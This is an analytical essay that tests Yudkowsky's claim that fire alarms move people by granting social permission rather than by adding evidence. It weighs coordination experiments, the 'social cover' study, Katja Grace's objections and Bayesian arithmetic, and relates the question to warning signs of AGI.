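# Do alarms grant permission or add evidence? Objections to the permission view

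## The claim that alarms grant permission

The usual explanation for why people go outside when a fire alarm rings is that the alarm is evidence of a fire. A fire is more likely when the alarm is ringing than when it is silent, so staying inside becomes riskier. A less obvious explanation is that the alarm removes the embarrassment of leaving. Someone who hurries out of a quiet room because of a faint smell of burning may look foolish, but not once the alarm has rung. On this account, people may already suspect a fire, and the alarm gives them permission to act on the suspicion.

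Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued for the permission account in a 2017 essay, *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His main subject was when to work on AGI safety. Some people had proposed waiting until AGI was clearly close. He replied that no event would ever make this clear to everyone at once, so people who waited for one would wait too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) by quoting a passage from near the end, where the reader has to choose between acting despite uncertainty and not acting.

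Critics of the permission account mainly argue that alarms carry real information, that people who hesitate often have real doubts, and that people seldom wait for general agreement before they act.

### From smoke to the bell

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students alone in a room filling with smoke responded far more often than students who had company. In his view, nobody wants to panic over something that turns out not to be an emergency, so each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to look calm.

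He then compares smoke coming from under a door, which is good evidence of a fire, with an alarm. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence, and he cannot recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a fire. Yet people leave more readily when they hear an alarm than when they see smoke. If they hesitated because they doubted that there was a fire, they ought to hesitate more at the alarm. Since they hesitate less, the doubt must be about something else. He writes, "The uncertain wobbling feeling comes from the worry that others believe differently."

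According to him, people do not notice this about themselves. They feel unsure, and they think this is because the danger seems low and they don't want to waste effort. He compares them to a sports fan who shouts that the home team will win but backs down when somebody proposes a bet. The fan has mistaken the thrill of shouting for an expectation of victory. In the same way, a person looking at smoke mistakes a fear of looking silly for a judgement about fire. The bell removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too.

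The comparison depends on an unstated premise, that smoke and alarms differ in nothing else that would matter to a person deciding whether to leave, but they do differ in other ways. A bell conventionally means "go outside". A person who sees a wisp of smoke has to work out what it is and what to do about it, and might hesitate for that reason. The argument also assumes that people have no trouble leaving when an alarm rings, and the essay offers no data for this.

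### The test of the shared estimate

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky gives readers a way to examine their own motives. His example is a person who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within N years and finds this too uncertain to act on. He asks this person to imagine that everyone else on Earth also puts the chance at 50 per cent, and that everyone thinks it right to carry out some policy, P, when the chance is that high. If doing P now feels very different, even though the estimate is the same, then the person's nervousness was not really about whether AGI might take much longer than N years.

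This is correct as far as it goes. The test holds the probability fixed, so a change in the probability cannot explain a change of feeling. But the imagined world differs from the real one in more than what is socially acceptable. Everyone in it has also concluded that P is the right response, which is relevant evidence for a person who had wondered whether P would do any good. The 50 per cent figure also has better support if the whole world arrived at it, rather than one worried person. So the test can separate doubt about the date from everything else that makes people nervous, but it cannot separate the fear of looking foolish from doubt about what to do.

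### Arguable smoke and no alarm

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that is beyond reasonable dispute. One reason is that an impressive feat by a machine is evidence about both the progress of AI and the difficulty of the feat. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned a little about AI and rather more about chess. They learned that a machine could play it superbly without techniques that carry over to other problems. Yudkowsky expects this to recur, since the first "impressive" tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was different and did reflect fairly general methods. But anyone could still argue that Go had merely turned out to be easier than it looked, and settling the matter would require statistics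 from a thousand Earths.

His other reason is that leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own jobs stopped feeling difficult, and when an AI struck them as smart in ways that still seemed magical. He thinks these conditions amount to waiting for AGI itself. So he predicts that nothing short of a running AGI will serve as an alarm, meaning a sign that everyone recognises and that lets people act without worrying that they are too early. Late in the essay, he allows that the future might surprise him on this, though he cannot see how. He adds that anyone who waited for general agreement on P would arrive when P was no longer neglected and one more person's help mattered least.

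### Who knows what, and how strongly

Several terms need exact definitions before anyone can test this argument.

Private knowledge is something a person knows without knowing whether anyone else knows it. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of neighbours who peer through cracks in their drapes and see vandalism in the courtyard.

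Shared knowledge is what everyone in a group knows, though they may not know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this "mutual knowledge" and gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. Similarly, once all the neighbours have looked, their private knowledge amounts to shared knowledge.

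A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the classroom, this happens when one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. If E(A) means "everyone in the group knows A", shared knowledge requires only E(A), while common knowledge also requires E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and so on.

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) told participants about the payoffs of a joint venture either separately, by a messenger to both, or over a loudspeaker. The content of the message can be the same in all three cases, but they treated only the loudspeaker as producing common knowledge. A fire alarm also produces common knowledge in this sense.

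De Freitas and colleagues propose that people treat any event they openly witness together as common knowledge, a shortcut that spares them from holding an infinite list of statements in mind, which nobody can do. In one of their studies, participants watched videos in which, for instance, two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from a hiding place. Participants then judged whether it was fair to credit a guard with a belief about the other's beliefs nested eighteen levels deep. When the guards had seen the spill openly, 89.5 per cent agreed, compared with 17.5 per cent when each had seen it from hiding. So it is at least psychologically realistic to think that a loud bell creates something that people treat as common knowledge.

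Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge what the others think or feel. In the case relevant to alarms, each person is privately worried but takes the others' outward calm as a sign that they are not worried. The term goes back to a 1931 book by the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, gives the example of a lecture where confused students don't raise their hands for fear of asking something stupid, and each concludes from seeing no other hands raised that the rest of the class has understood.

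Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of pluralistic ignorance should include fear of the social consequences of honesty. Bjerring and colleagues (2014) left it out. They define pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which all members of a group believe something, but each thinks everyone else believes the opposite, acts as if they believed the opposite too, and treats the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what the others believe. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* adds the condition that people act this way because they expect to suffer socially if they are honest.

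The amended version suits Yudkowsky better, but it still poses a difficulty for him. People in pluralistic ignorance hide their own worry for social reasons, but they also treat other people's calm as evidence. If that calm makes them think a fire is less likely, their hesitation is partly ordinary doubt about the fire. An alarm might then get them moving by correcting a false belief.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable a signal is if the danger is real than if it is not:

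P(signal | danger) / P(signal | no danger)

Suppose an alarm rings on 90 per cent of days when a building has a fire and on 1 per cent of days when it does not. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for it. Multiplying the odds of a fire before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. If fires break out on one day in 10,000, the alarm raises the chance of a fire from 0.01 per cent to a little under 0.9 per cent.

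With these invented figures, more than 99 in every 100 alarms in the building would be false, yet each alarm would still make a fire about ninety times as likely as it was before. Yudkowsky's remark that he has never met a fire behind an alarm is about how often alarms turn out to be right, which depends heavily on how rare fires are. It does not show that the likelihood ratio is low. His comparison can still hold, since smoke under a door may well have a higher ratio, but an alarm can be weaker evidence than smoke and still be strong evidence.

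### Taking the claim apart

The permission claim is that an alarm moves people mainly by making it socially safe to act, rather than by raising their estimate of the danger. The claim and Yudkowsky's use of it contain three statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

- Alarms add little evidence. People do not learn enough from the bell, about the danger or about what to do, to explain why they leave.
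- Hesitation is social and not epistemic. People who hold back at an ambiguous sign are mostly worried about how they will look, and only secondarily unsure whether the danger is real.
- Action waits for common knowledge. People hold back until a public event makes it plain to all of them that reacting is acceptable.

The information objection disputes the essay's claim that the bell is weak evidence. One could test the objection by checking whether people respond more readily to more reliable or more specific alarms when all the alarms are equally public. If the objection succeeds, it also weakens the essay's inference that hesitation is social, which rests partly on that claim. Yudkowsky could still cite the bystander experiments, which do not depend on how strong the bell is as evidence.

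The rational doubt objection is to the statement about hesitation. On this view, people are often unsure of a danger for defensible reasons and would be unsure even if nobody were watching. The useful evidence for judging this objection is about what people believe when they hold back and what they do when alone.

Someone could accept both statements and still raise the gradual action objection, that action does not wait for common knowledge because people and institutions usually act bit by bit as evidence and discussion build up. This is a historical claim. It can be tested by checking whether responses to past risks came before or after everyone openly agreed. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, tentatively grants one part of Yudkowsky's view, that fear of embarrassment suppresses caution, but rejects his account of what alarms do.

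The statement about common knowledge matters most for his advice about AI. Suppose that alarm bells provide almost no information and that people are afraid to react to smoke. If concern still spreads, because evidence accumulates and a few people are willing to risk ridicule, then the lack of an alarm slows the response but doesn't prevent it.

### The separate argument about timing

In a large part of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of a major technology is very hard to forecast, even for the people about to build it. This argument has nothing to do with embarrassment. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Progress depends on what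 the best-informed people know, and everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them and by the tools they have. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it took for the best work of the whole neural network field to become a week's work for one graduate student, the most common answer was five years.

He had also asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers that forecast machines would outperform people at every task in 44 years. When the question was worded differently and asked about every occupation, the forecast was 121 years.

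If this argument is right, nobody should count on a clear sign well ahead of AGI, so waiting for one before starting is a poor plan for both the timid and the sincerely unconvinced. Yudkowsky also borrows an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell for starting now even if the date is known. If people learned that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start thinking about it today. Both arguments can hold even if the permission claim is wrong, because neither depends on why people leave buildings when an alarm sounds.

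The argument about timing poses a problem for the claim that hesitation is social. If the signs are as hard to read as Yudkowsky says, people have good reason to be unsure about them, and social psychology isn't needed to explain why they hesitate. He answers that being unsure of the date is a poor excuse for waiting. A 50 per cent chance within N years may be enough to act on, and if people treat it as too little, he thinks the reason is fear of looking foolish. That is a claim about how people behave when others are watching, and the history of flight and fission cannot establish it.

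## Evidence that public signals free people to act

A bell can inform people and spare them embarrassment at the same moment, so watching them respond to one cannot show which effect got them moving. A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose a woman in a quiet room thinks the chance of a fire is q, and that staying through a real fire would cost her L. Leaving would cost her e in embarrassment, but only if the others don't think it reasonable to leave. She puts the chance that they do at p. If there are no other costs, she does better to go when

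qL > (1 − p)e

Let L be 1,000, e be 20 and q be 1 per cent. The left side is then 10, so she goes only if p is above one half. A bell that raised q above 2 per cent would get her out even if she were certain that everybody would laugh. A bell that raised p to three quarters would also get her out, without changing her opinion about the fire. The permission claim is that alarms work mainly by raising p.

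To test this, researchers need to change p while holding q constant. In several experiments that come close to this, everyone receives the same facts, and the researchers vary only how publicly the facts arrive or whether a person can cite them to others.

### The same price by messenger and by loudspeaker

In the experiments behind *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that came only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher faced the matching choice. The price of hot dogs that day made working together worthwhile for both.

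Participants learned the price from a messenger or over the loudspeaker. Those with private knowledge could not tell whether their partner had heard it. Those with shared knowledge knew that their partner had heard it, and in one of two versions they also knew that their partner knew they had heard it.

Kyle Thomas, the lead author, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* that about 15 per cent of people took the risk of working together when their knowledge was private, about 50 per cent when it was shared and about 85 per cent when it came over the loudspeaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* rounds the figures to 10 per cent, just under half and 90 per cent. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with a total of 1,033 participants. Thomas said the rate for private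 knowledge stayed at about 15 per cent even when his team changed the payoffs or the number of players.

The price was the same in every condition, so the jump cannot come from better news about hot dogs. The loudspeaker adds information about the other player. Suppose rolls earn the baker 2, while buns earn 3 if the butcher makes hot dogs and nothing if he doesn't. Buns are then worth the risk only if the chance that the butcher will make hot dogs is above two thirds. The baker has very good reason to think so after a loudspeaker announcement but little after a private message.

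Economists have a general version of this idea. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) describe how people who want to conform give public information extra weight, because it also helps them match what everyone else does. If this is right, a public alarm and a private tip-off could have very different effects even if they had the same likelihood ratio.

All of this fits the permission claim, but embarrassment plays no part in the baker's choice. A baker who makes buns loses money if the butcher doesn't make sausages, whereas someone who leaves a burning building alone is as safe as someone who leaves in a crowd. In the arithmetic above, a high enough q outweighs any amount of embarrassment, but no price is high enough to prevent the baker's loss when the butcher doesn't take part. For the game to resemble an evacuation, fear of other people's opinions must make leaving worthwhile only if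 others leave too, and it is disputable whether protective action usually works like that. The incentives are different again when one person's help is enough for everyone, as in the bystander experiments that Thomas and colleagues ran later.

### How public a signal has to be

Half of the participants took the risk with only shared knowledge, so common knowledge is not always necessary. In another experiment, reported in *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012), common knowledge was not even the best condition. Pairs of players each chose a number from 1 to 7. A player's payoff was 6, plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the amount by which the player's own number exceeded the lower one. Two players who both chose 7 got 13 each, and two who both chose 1 got 7 each. A player who chose 7 against a partner's 1 got only 1.

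After some practice rounds, the players received advice to choose 7. Just knowing that both had received it made them coordinate on 7 more often than players without advice. Under some conditions, players who knew that they both knew about the advice coordinated more often than players for whom it was common knowledge. Devetag and colleagues had expected the opposite. The players already understood the payoffs, so perhaps they needed only a suggestion of which number to choose.

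*Does communication help people coordinate?* describes a game in which 20 people in a network had to agree on the same choice, though each could see only their neighbours' choices. Agreement became more likely when people could message the whole group, but not when they could message only their neighbours. This fits the idea that a signal has to reach everyone, although a message to the whole group also gives people more facts than a message to a few neighbours.

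None of these games shows what players are thinking. De Freitas and colleagues make this point about the earlier coordination studies, including those by Thomas, which share some authors with the new paper. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about one another. A loudspeaker might likewise prompt people to cooperate without their working out who knows what.

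Their two studies therefore asked about beliefs directly. In the first, 60 people read stories like one in which two neighbours, Edward and Sally, learn of a car crash. When the neighbours had watched the crash together, readers were 87.7 per cent confident, on average, that Edward believed it had happened. They were 76.2 per cent confident that he believed Sally knew he was aware of it, and their confidence fell only to 72.5 per cent for a belief with six such layers. So when an event is public, people seem to infer that everyone knows that everyone knows about it.

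People also infer what others know when they have no grounds to. In the video study, the guards who were hiding when they saw the coffee spill had no grounds for beliefs about what the other knew, yet participants' average confidence in such beliefs was between 30 and 36 per cent. Two of the three researchers made the same kind of mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it.

If people treat whatever they openly witness together as common knowledge, then smoke in a crowded room should qualify, since everyone can see it and can see the others seeing it. The difference between smoke and a bell must therefore have something to do with meaning, not just with being public. A group may have common knowledge that there is smoke, but not that the smoke is dangerous or that leaving is sensible. The butchers and bakers didn't have this problem because they all knew what a high price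 meant. A bell's conventional meaning supplies the missing common knowledge, which helps both the permission claim and its rivals.

### A soap opera heard alone and in company

Eric Arias compared private and public messages outside the laboratory, in an experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico (*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, 2019). With UNESCO, he arranged a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The town had no radio station, but it had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, and hills kept the sound from reaching some houses.

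Some randomly chosen households outside the loudspeaker's reach received the programme on a CD, and fieldworkers hinted to each that it might be the only one to get it. Everyone within reach could hear the broadcast, and randomly chosen households there were also invited to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households, including some outside the loudspeaker's reach who had received nothing.

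The CD had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes. Compared with people given the CD, people invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a women's support group, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. They also thought the community took violence against women more seriously, by 0.65 standard deviations. The script had lines about what the citizens of Quialana believed, so people with the CD heard about their neighbours' views too, but apparently hearing this at home from an actor was not enough.

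This is the closest thing to a field test of the permission claim's mechanism, and it supports that mechanism, though less strongly than the headline comparison suggests. Only about one in four of the invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria, so much of the effect must have come from the invitation, the broadcast or conversations afterwards. Arias cannot separate the effect of knowing that others were listening from the effect of discussion that may have followed. Also, whether people could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills rather than random assignment. The two parts of town looked similar in housing records but may have differed in unrecorded ways.

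People who were within range of the loudspeaker but had no invitation are a better match for people who hear a bell. Compared with people who got nothing, they too thought the community took the problem more seriously, by 0.43 standard deviations. But they were only about 1 percentage point more likely to sign the petition, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They were 10 points more likely to say they would intervene in a beating, though this result was borderline.

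The null result for the CD is also imprecise, because only 59 people in the survey had received one. The data are still compatible with a benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations on an index that combines all the outcomes.

One unwelcome effect was that people invited to the meeting were more pessimistic than people given the CD about whether violence would decline in the next generation. One explanation Arias offers is that the public event gave them a more accurate idea of how common violence already was. If he is right, public delivery also changed people's estimate of the problem, so in the terms of the arithmetic it may have changed q as well as p.

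### An article to point to

An alarm might also give people a reason they can cite for leaving. Someone who leaves a meeting can say "the alarm rang", and nobody will think they left out of nerves. Economists call this social cover, a reason people can give others so that an action doesn't reflect badly on them. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on people with an unpopular opinion.

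The study looked at opposition among American liberals to the movement to "defund the police", meaning to cut police budgets. Most Democrats did not want the cuts, but 80 per cent of Democrats surveyed for the study expected a significant or strong backlash if they opposed the movement on social media. In the main experiment, Democrats and independents with Twitter accounts read a *Washington Post* article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police on the streets means less violent crime. They could then join a campaign against defunding. Those who joined saw the article again, and the researchers asked whether they would allow a tweet about the campaign to be posted from their own accounts.

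The tweet had two versions, both of which linked to the article. One said that the person had seen the article before joining the campaign, and the other said after. Both were true, since everyone had seen it both before and after joining. But only the "before" version suggested that the evidence might have led the person to join.

This small change separates cover from persuasion. An article can make people readier to speak in at least three ways. It can convince them, give them hope of convincing others, or protect them from suspicion about their motives. Everybody in the experiment had read the same article and had already joined, so persuasion was equal in the two groups. Their followers would see the same link either way, so the hope of persuading others was about equal. The remaining difference was protection from suspicion. Across two rounds a year apart, with 1,058 people, 55 per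 cent agreed to the "after" tweet and 66 per cent to the "before" tweet.

To check whether people just dislike the "after" wording, the researchers ran the same comparison with campaigns to protect the Amazon rainforest and to abolish daylight saving time, causes that carry little stigma. The wording made no significant difference in either case. They also asked another group what share of their followers each tweet would win over, and the average guesses were close, at 25 per cent for "after" and 27 per cent for "before".

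The cover also made the audience less likely to punish the author. A separate group of 1,040 Democrats and independents saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a one-dollar bonus, at no gain to themselves. Of those who saw the "after" tweet, 47 per cent denied the bonus, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw the "before" tweet. Among conservatives, too, the share willing to tweet about joining a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants rose from 47 to 64 per cent when they could cite a Fox News clip as their reason for joining.

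This study is the best support for the permission claim. Its participants already held the opinion, just as the people in Yudkowsky's example already suspect a fire, and what changed was how their behaviour would look. The effect is not small. In a separate test, the police article shifted private attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations, while the cover it provided shifted willingness to tweet by 0.25. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that cover can matter at least as much as persuasion.

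Still, more than half of the participants were willing to post without cover. They were a select group, since they had connected their accounts to the survey and joined the campaign. They did not know that no tweet would ever go out. The researchers had promised to post only after recruiting someone in every US county, and they made sure they never reached that goal.

The social stakes were also higher than in a smoky room. A liberal who opposes defunding risks looking racist to friends and employers, while someone who goes outside for no reason risks a few minutes of awkwardness. In the rainforest and daylight saving experiments, where people had little to fear from their audience, cover made no detectable difference. The benefit of an alarm as cover must therefore depend on how much people dread looking silly, and *Justifying Dissent* provides no evidence about that dread.

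### Permission that depends on evidence

The mathematical model in the same paper complicates the contrast between evidence and permission. A person in the model decides whether to speak up for a change of policy. Speaking is more attractive the better the policy seems for society and the more the person's own tastes favour it. But the audience disapproves of those tastes, and the social penalty for speaking grows with how strong the audience infers them to be.

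Evidence enters as a signal s about the policy's value to society. It equals the true value plus random noise. If people expected the value w₀ beforehand, they expect w₁ after seeing the signal:

w₁ = w₀ + k(s − w₀)

Here k is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. It is close to 1 for very reliable evidence and close to 0 for evidence that is nearly all noise.

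Suppose the signal is favourable. If the audience doesn't know that the speaker has seen it, the speaker's opinion of the policy improves but the social penalty for speaking stays the same. More people speak because they think better of the policy, which is persuasion. If the audience does know, it has an innocent explanation for what the speaker says, so the social penalty falls too. The further increase in people speaking, including moderates who had kept quiet for fear of looking extreme, is the effect of cover.

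Both effects shrink as the noise grows. When k reaches 0, the signal persuades nobody. It also gives the speaker no excuse, because the audience knows that it could not have changed a reasonable person's mind. Evidence can excuse a speaker even if the audience finds it unconvincing, as long as the audience believes that the speaker might have been convinced.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with a weaker tweet, which kept the link but dropped the references to a Princeton professor and to strong scientific evidence. In a hypothetical version of the choice, "before" raised willingness to post by about 11 points with the original tweet and by 5 with the weaker one, and the smaller increase could be chance. The share of the audience denying the bonus also fell less, by about 2 points instead of 7. These results suggest that the weaker tweet gave less cover, but the samples were too small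 to establish it.

If the model is right, there is a problem with Yudkowsky's argument. He infers that the bell gives permission because it is weak evidence, but weak evidence should give little permission. A bell that everyone knew to be random would be no excuse for walking out of a meeting. If real alarms are a good excuse, it may be because most people think a sensible person would take them seriously.

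He can reasonably reply that rules and customs also excuse people. Nobody thinks employees are foolish for filing out during what they know is a drill. Weak reasons sometimes work too. Bursztyn and colleagues mention a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and others, in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, whether the reason was good or bad. So an excuse does not always need evidence. But evidence can provide one, and then the same bell raises one person's estimate of the danger and gives another, who was already worried, a reason to cite for acting.

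Permission seems to come in degrees, and evidence can provide some of it without being the undisputed sign that Yudkowsky has in mind. Anyone who disliked the conclusion of a newspaper opinion piece could argue with it, yet being able to cite the piece made people noticeably readier to say in public what they already thought.

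## The objection that alarms carry information

Permission is only useful to someone who already suspects a fire. Many people who hear an alarm suspect nothing, because they are asleep or on another floor, and they first learn of a possible fire from the alarm. Grace (2021) guesses that alarms help mainly by giving people this information. She ranks common knowledge well below it and discusses several other ways alarms might get people out of a building.

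### What an alarm might do

Grace admits that her guess about alerting comes mostly from prior expectation. When she searched for phrases like "fire alarm saved my life", she found stories about people who woke in the night or learned of a fire elsewhere in the building. She found none about a group who sat in smoke and felt able to leave only when the alarm rang, though she notes that few people would want to tell that story. She also vaguely remembered statistics suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake, but she could not find most of the data again and gave it little weight.

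Official figures are better evidence for her guess than her memory was. OCFA, the fire authority for Orange County in California, cites a US Fire Administration figure that half of deaths in home fires occur between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. That is a third of the day, so deaths are about twice as frequent per hour at night as at other times. According to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA highlights importance of working smoke alarms in U.S. homes* (2024), the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) says that working alarms reduce the risk of dying by 60 per cent. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, which uses data from 2012 to 2016, gives a death rate per 1,000 reported fires that is more than twice as high in homes without a working alarm. Households that keep their alarms working may be more careful in other ways too, so alarms may not account for the whole difference. But people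 at home at night have few strangers around to make them feel embarrassed, so permission is unlikely to explain much of the benefit.

None of this applies to the people Yudkowsky has in mind, who are awake and have already seen the smoke. Alarms could save lives mostly by waking people and still affect a crowded room mainly by making it acceptable to leave. He thinks the world's situation with AI is like the crowded room.

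Grace's other mechanisms do apply to people who are awake. One is that an alarm is evidence that doesn't depend on the hearer's judgement. If she got up to look for a fire because she smelled smoke, her housemates might think she was being foolish, but if an alarm had gone off she would seem reasonable. She compares this to a hypochondriac who can point to a reading from a medical device. The alarm provides the same social cover that Bursztyn and colleagues measured with their newspaper article, and it doesn't have to be public to do so. Grace thinks this mechanism explains more about alarms than common knowledge does.

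She also gives a large role to authority. The people she has seen leave when an alarm rang were mostly in schools and dormitories, where the institution required it. Anyone who stays risks a row with the university police or the fire brigade, so even people with no fear of fire have a reason to go. She describes a filmed experiment in which people heard an alarm and sat waiting for someone to tell them what to do, many of them increasingly nervous, but responded very quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Authority has limits, though, since Leytem and Stark (2016) found in *The Role of Social Influence on How Residence Hall Inhabitants Respond* that a quarter of the residents they surveyed reported ignoring alarms.

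People can also commit in advance to acting on an alarm. Someone who says "I'm not too worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes off I'll go outside" can later leave without seeming very frightened. Grace doubts that this matters much in fires, but thinks some people approach AI this way. Finally, the noise itself may be a reason to leave. Grace once lived in an Oxford dormitory whose alarm rang so often that by the last few times she was fairly unconcerned about fire, but she still remembers the horror of the sound.

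Only some of these mechanisms give people information. Waking someone up does, and so does telling them to leave, since the information objection covers what to do as well as how great the danger is. An unbearable noise instead gives everyone a reason to go outside that has nothing to do with fear, and Grace thinks free beer in the car park would work in the same way. Such a reason makes leaving socially safe, which is what alarms do according to the permission claim. Her catalogue is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that alarms work by creating common knowledge than to the permission claim in general.

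### Why Grace doubts common knowledge

Yudkowsky writes that an alarm creates common knowledge that there is a fire, but he also thinks there is hardly ever a fire when one sounds. Grace therefore looks for something else that an alarm might make common knowledge.

People might know that a fire alarm is ringing, since a bell is hard to miss, and they can't dismiss it as a nervous person mistaking steam for smoke. But each of them must still decide how seriously to take it, and that decision can make them look timid or calm.

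Or they might all know there is a small chance of fire, say 1 per cent. This could work in theory. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, but worries that her friends will think she is running from a risk of 0.01 per cent, may be less willing to leave than someone whose whole group agrees on 1 per cent. Grace doubts that this happens in practice, because people have no idea what probability an alarm implies. She also doubts that smoke is much less public than a bell. If the others are alert enough to notice a person leaving, they have probably noticed the smoke too. If they haven't, they have no reason to think the person is leaving out of fear.

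The version she likes best is that everyone knows it is right to leave. This would spare people the awkward judgements of how likely a fire is and how likely it has to be before they should go. But she expects people to complain on the way out that there is no real fire, which doesn't suggest they agree that leaving is right. She also expects that if her own house alarm went off without any smoke, and she stood outside and called the fire brigade, she would look silly and few people would join her.

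She also argues, more generally, that people know alarms sometimes fail to make leaving respectable. Someone who hears an alarm therefore cannot be certain that everyone now accepts leaving, let alone that everyone knows that everyone accepts it.

That is a good argument against common knowledge in the strict sense, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on it. The woman in the quiet room leaves once she thinks it likely enough that the others would find leaving reasonable. A bell that raised her estimate of this from 30 to 90 per cent could be enough to make her leave, even though she would still have some doubt.

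### Rules made in advance

Grace's most original point is that people build alarms. Somebody decided how much smoke should set off a fire alarm, and somebody else decided what people should do when it rings. By contrast, Yudkowsky's essay gave her the impression that the missing alarm for AI was a development in the world so clear that nobody could dispute it.

She imagines that people had discovered fire alarms as natural objects, just as sensitive to fire as the real ones, and doubts that anyone would run outside as fast. This thought experiment keeps the evidence the same but removes the social arrangements around it. If she is right, evidence about the danger cannot fully explain why people leave. That counts against a simple version of the information objection, though it fits the version that includes information about what to do.

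Making rules in advance also avoids embarrassment. A dean who requires students to leave whenever the alarm rings does not have to look frightened each time. The university police who enforce the rule are probably following a protocol of their own. Somebody must have chosen caution freely at some point, but a person who writes a cautious policy long before any fire doesn't look panicky. Grace suggests deliberately using such rules wherever people on the spot have an incentive to underreact.

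For AI, she recommends finding measurable benchmarks ahead of time and getting authoritative bodies to agree on what precautions to take if a system meets them. She does not claim that such an alarm would be accurate. A dormitory alarm is no more reliable than the residents' own judgment about whether burnt toast calls for the fire brigade, and an alarm for AI might be no more reliable than ordinary people's judgment of the risk. The AI alarm could still be useful if people are consistently too cautious about showing concern.

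Yudkowsky was pessimistic about proposals of this kind. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he wrote that nobody had described such an alarm with a convincing argument for how much time would remain after it rang, and that if somebody did, he expected the next person's proposal to be completely different. He also thought that institutions already handling the subject badly would not become competent when a sign appeared. These are serious obstacles to building an alarm, but they are not evidence that existing alarms work by granting permission. They also leave open whether people would act on a rule they had managed to agree on.

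### A signal that is usually false

A signal can justify leaving even if it is nearly always wrong. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a fire in a building in any given hour is 1 in 100,000. The alarm sounds in 90 per cent of fires and in 1 of every 2,000 hours without a fire. The likelihood ratio is

0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800

The odds of a fire were 1 to 99,999 before the alarm. Multiplying them by 1,800 gives odds of about 0.018 to 1, which is a chance of about 1.8 per cent.

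This building has about 56 false alarms for every real one. A tenant who went outside for forty alarms would have a roughly even chance of never encountering a fire, just as Yudkowsky cannot recall encountering one.

Suppose the interruption of leaving counts as 1 unit of harm, and staying inside during a fire counts as 1,000. Leaving is then better if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Before the alarm, the chance was a hundredth of that threshold. After it, the chance is nearly 18 times the threshold. So, without considering what the neighbours think, the tenant is right to stay before the alarm and to leave after it.

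Enough embarrassment could reverse this, as it could for the woman in the quiet room, but only if it counted for more than about 16.7 units. The calculation proves only that information can be enough.

With the same costs, leaving would be worthwhile even if the alarm were much less reliable than this and rang falsely every five days or so. Real alarms may be more reliable. Grace recalls, without being sure of the figure, that at least 15 per cent of alarms that automatically call the fire department indicate a real fire.

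### Why smoke is harder to act on

Yudkowsky has a strong reply, which is to apply the same arithmetic to smoke. If smoke under a door means a dangerous fire one time in five, staying has an expected loss of 200 units, and the case for leaving is far stronger than for the bell. Yet by his account people hesitate at the smoke and leave at the bell. The arithmetic explains why it is sensible to leave when an alarm rings, but if he is right about how people behave, it cannot explain this difference.

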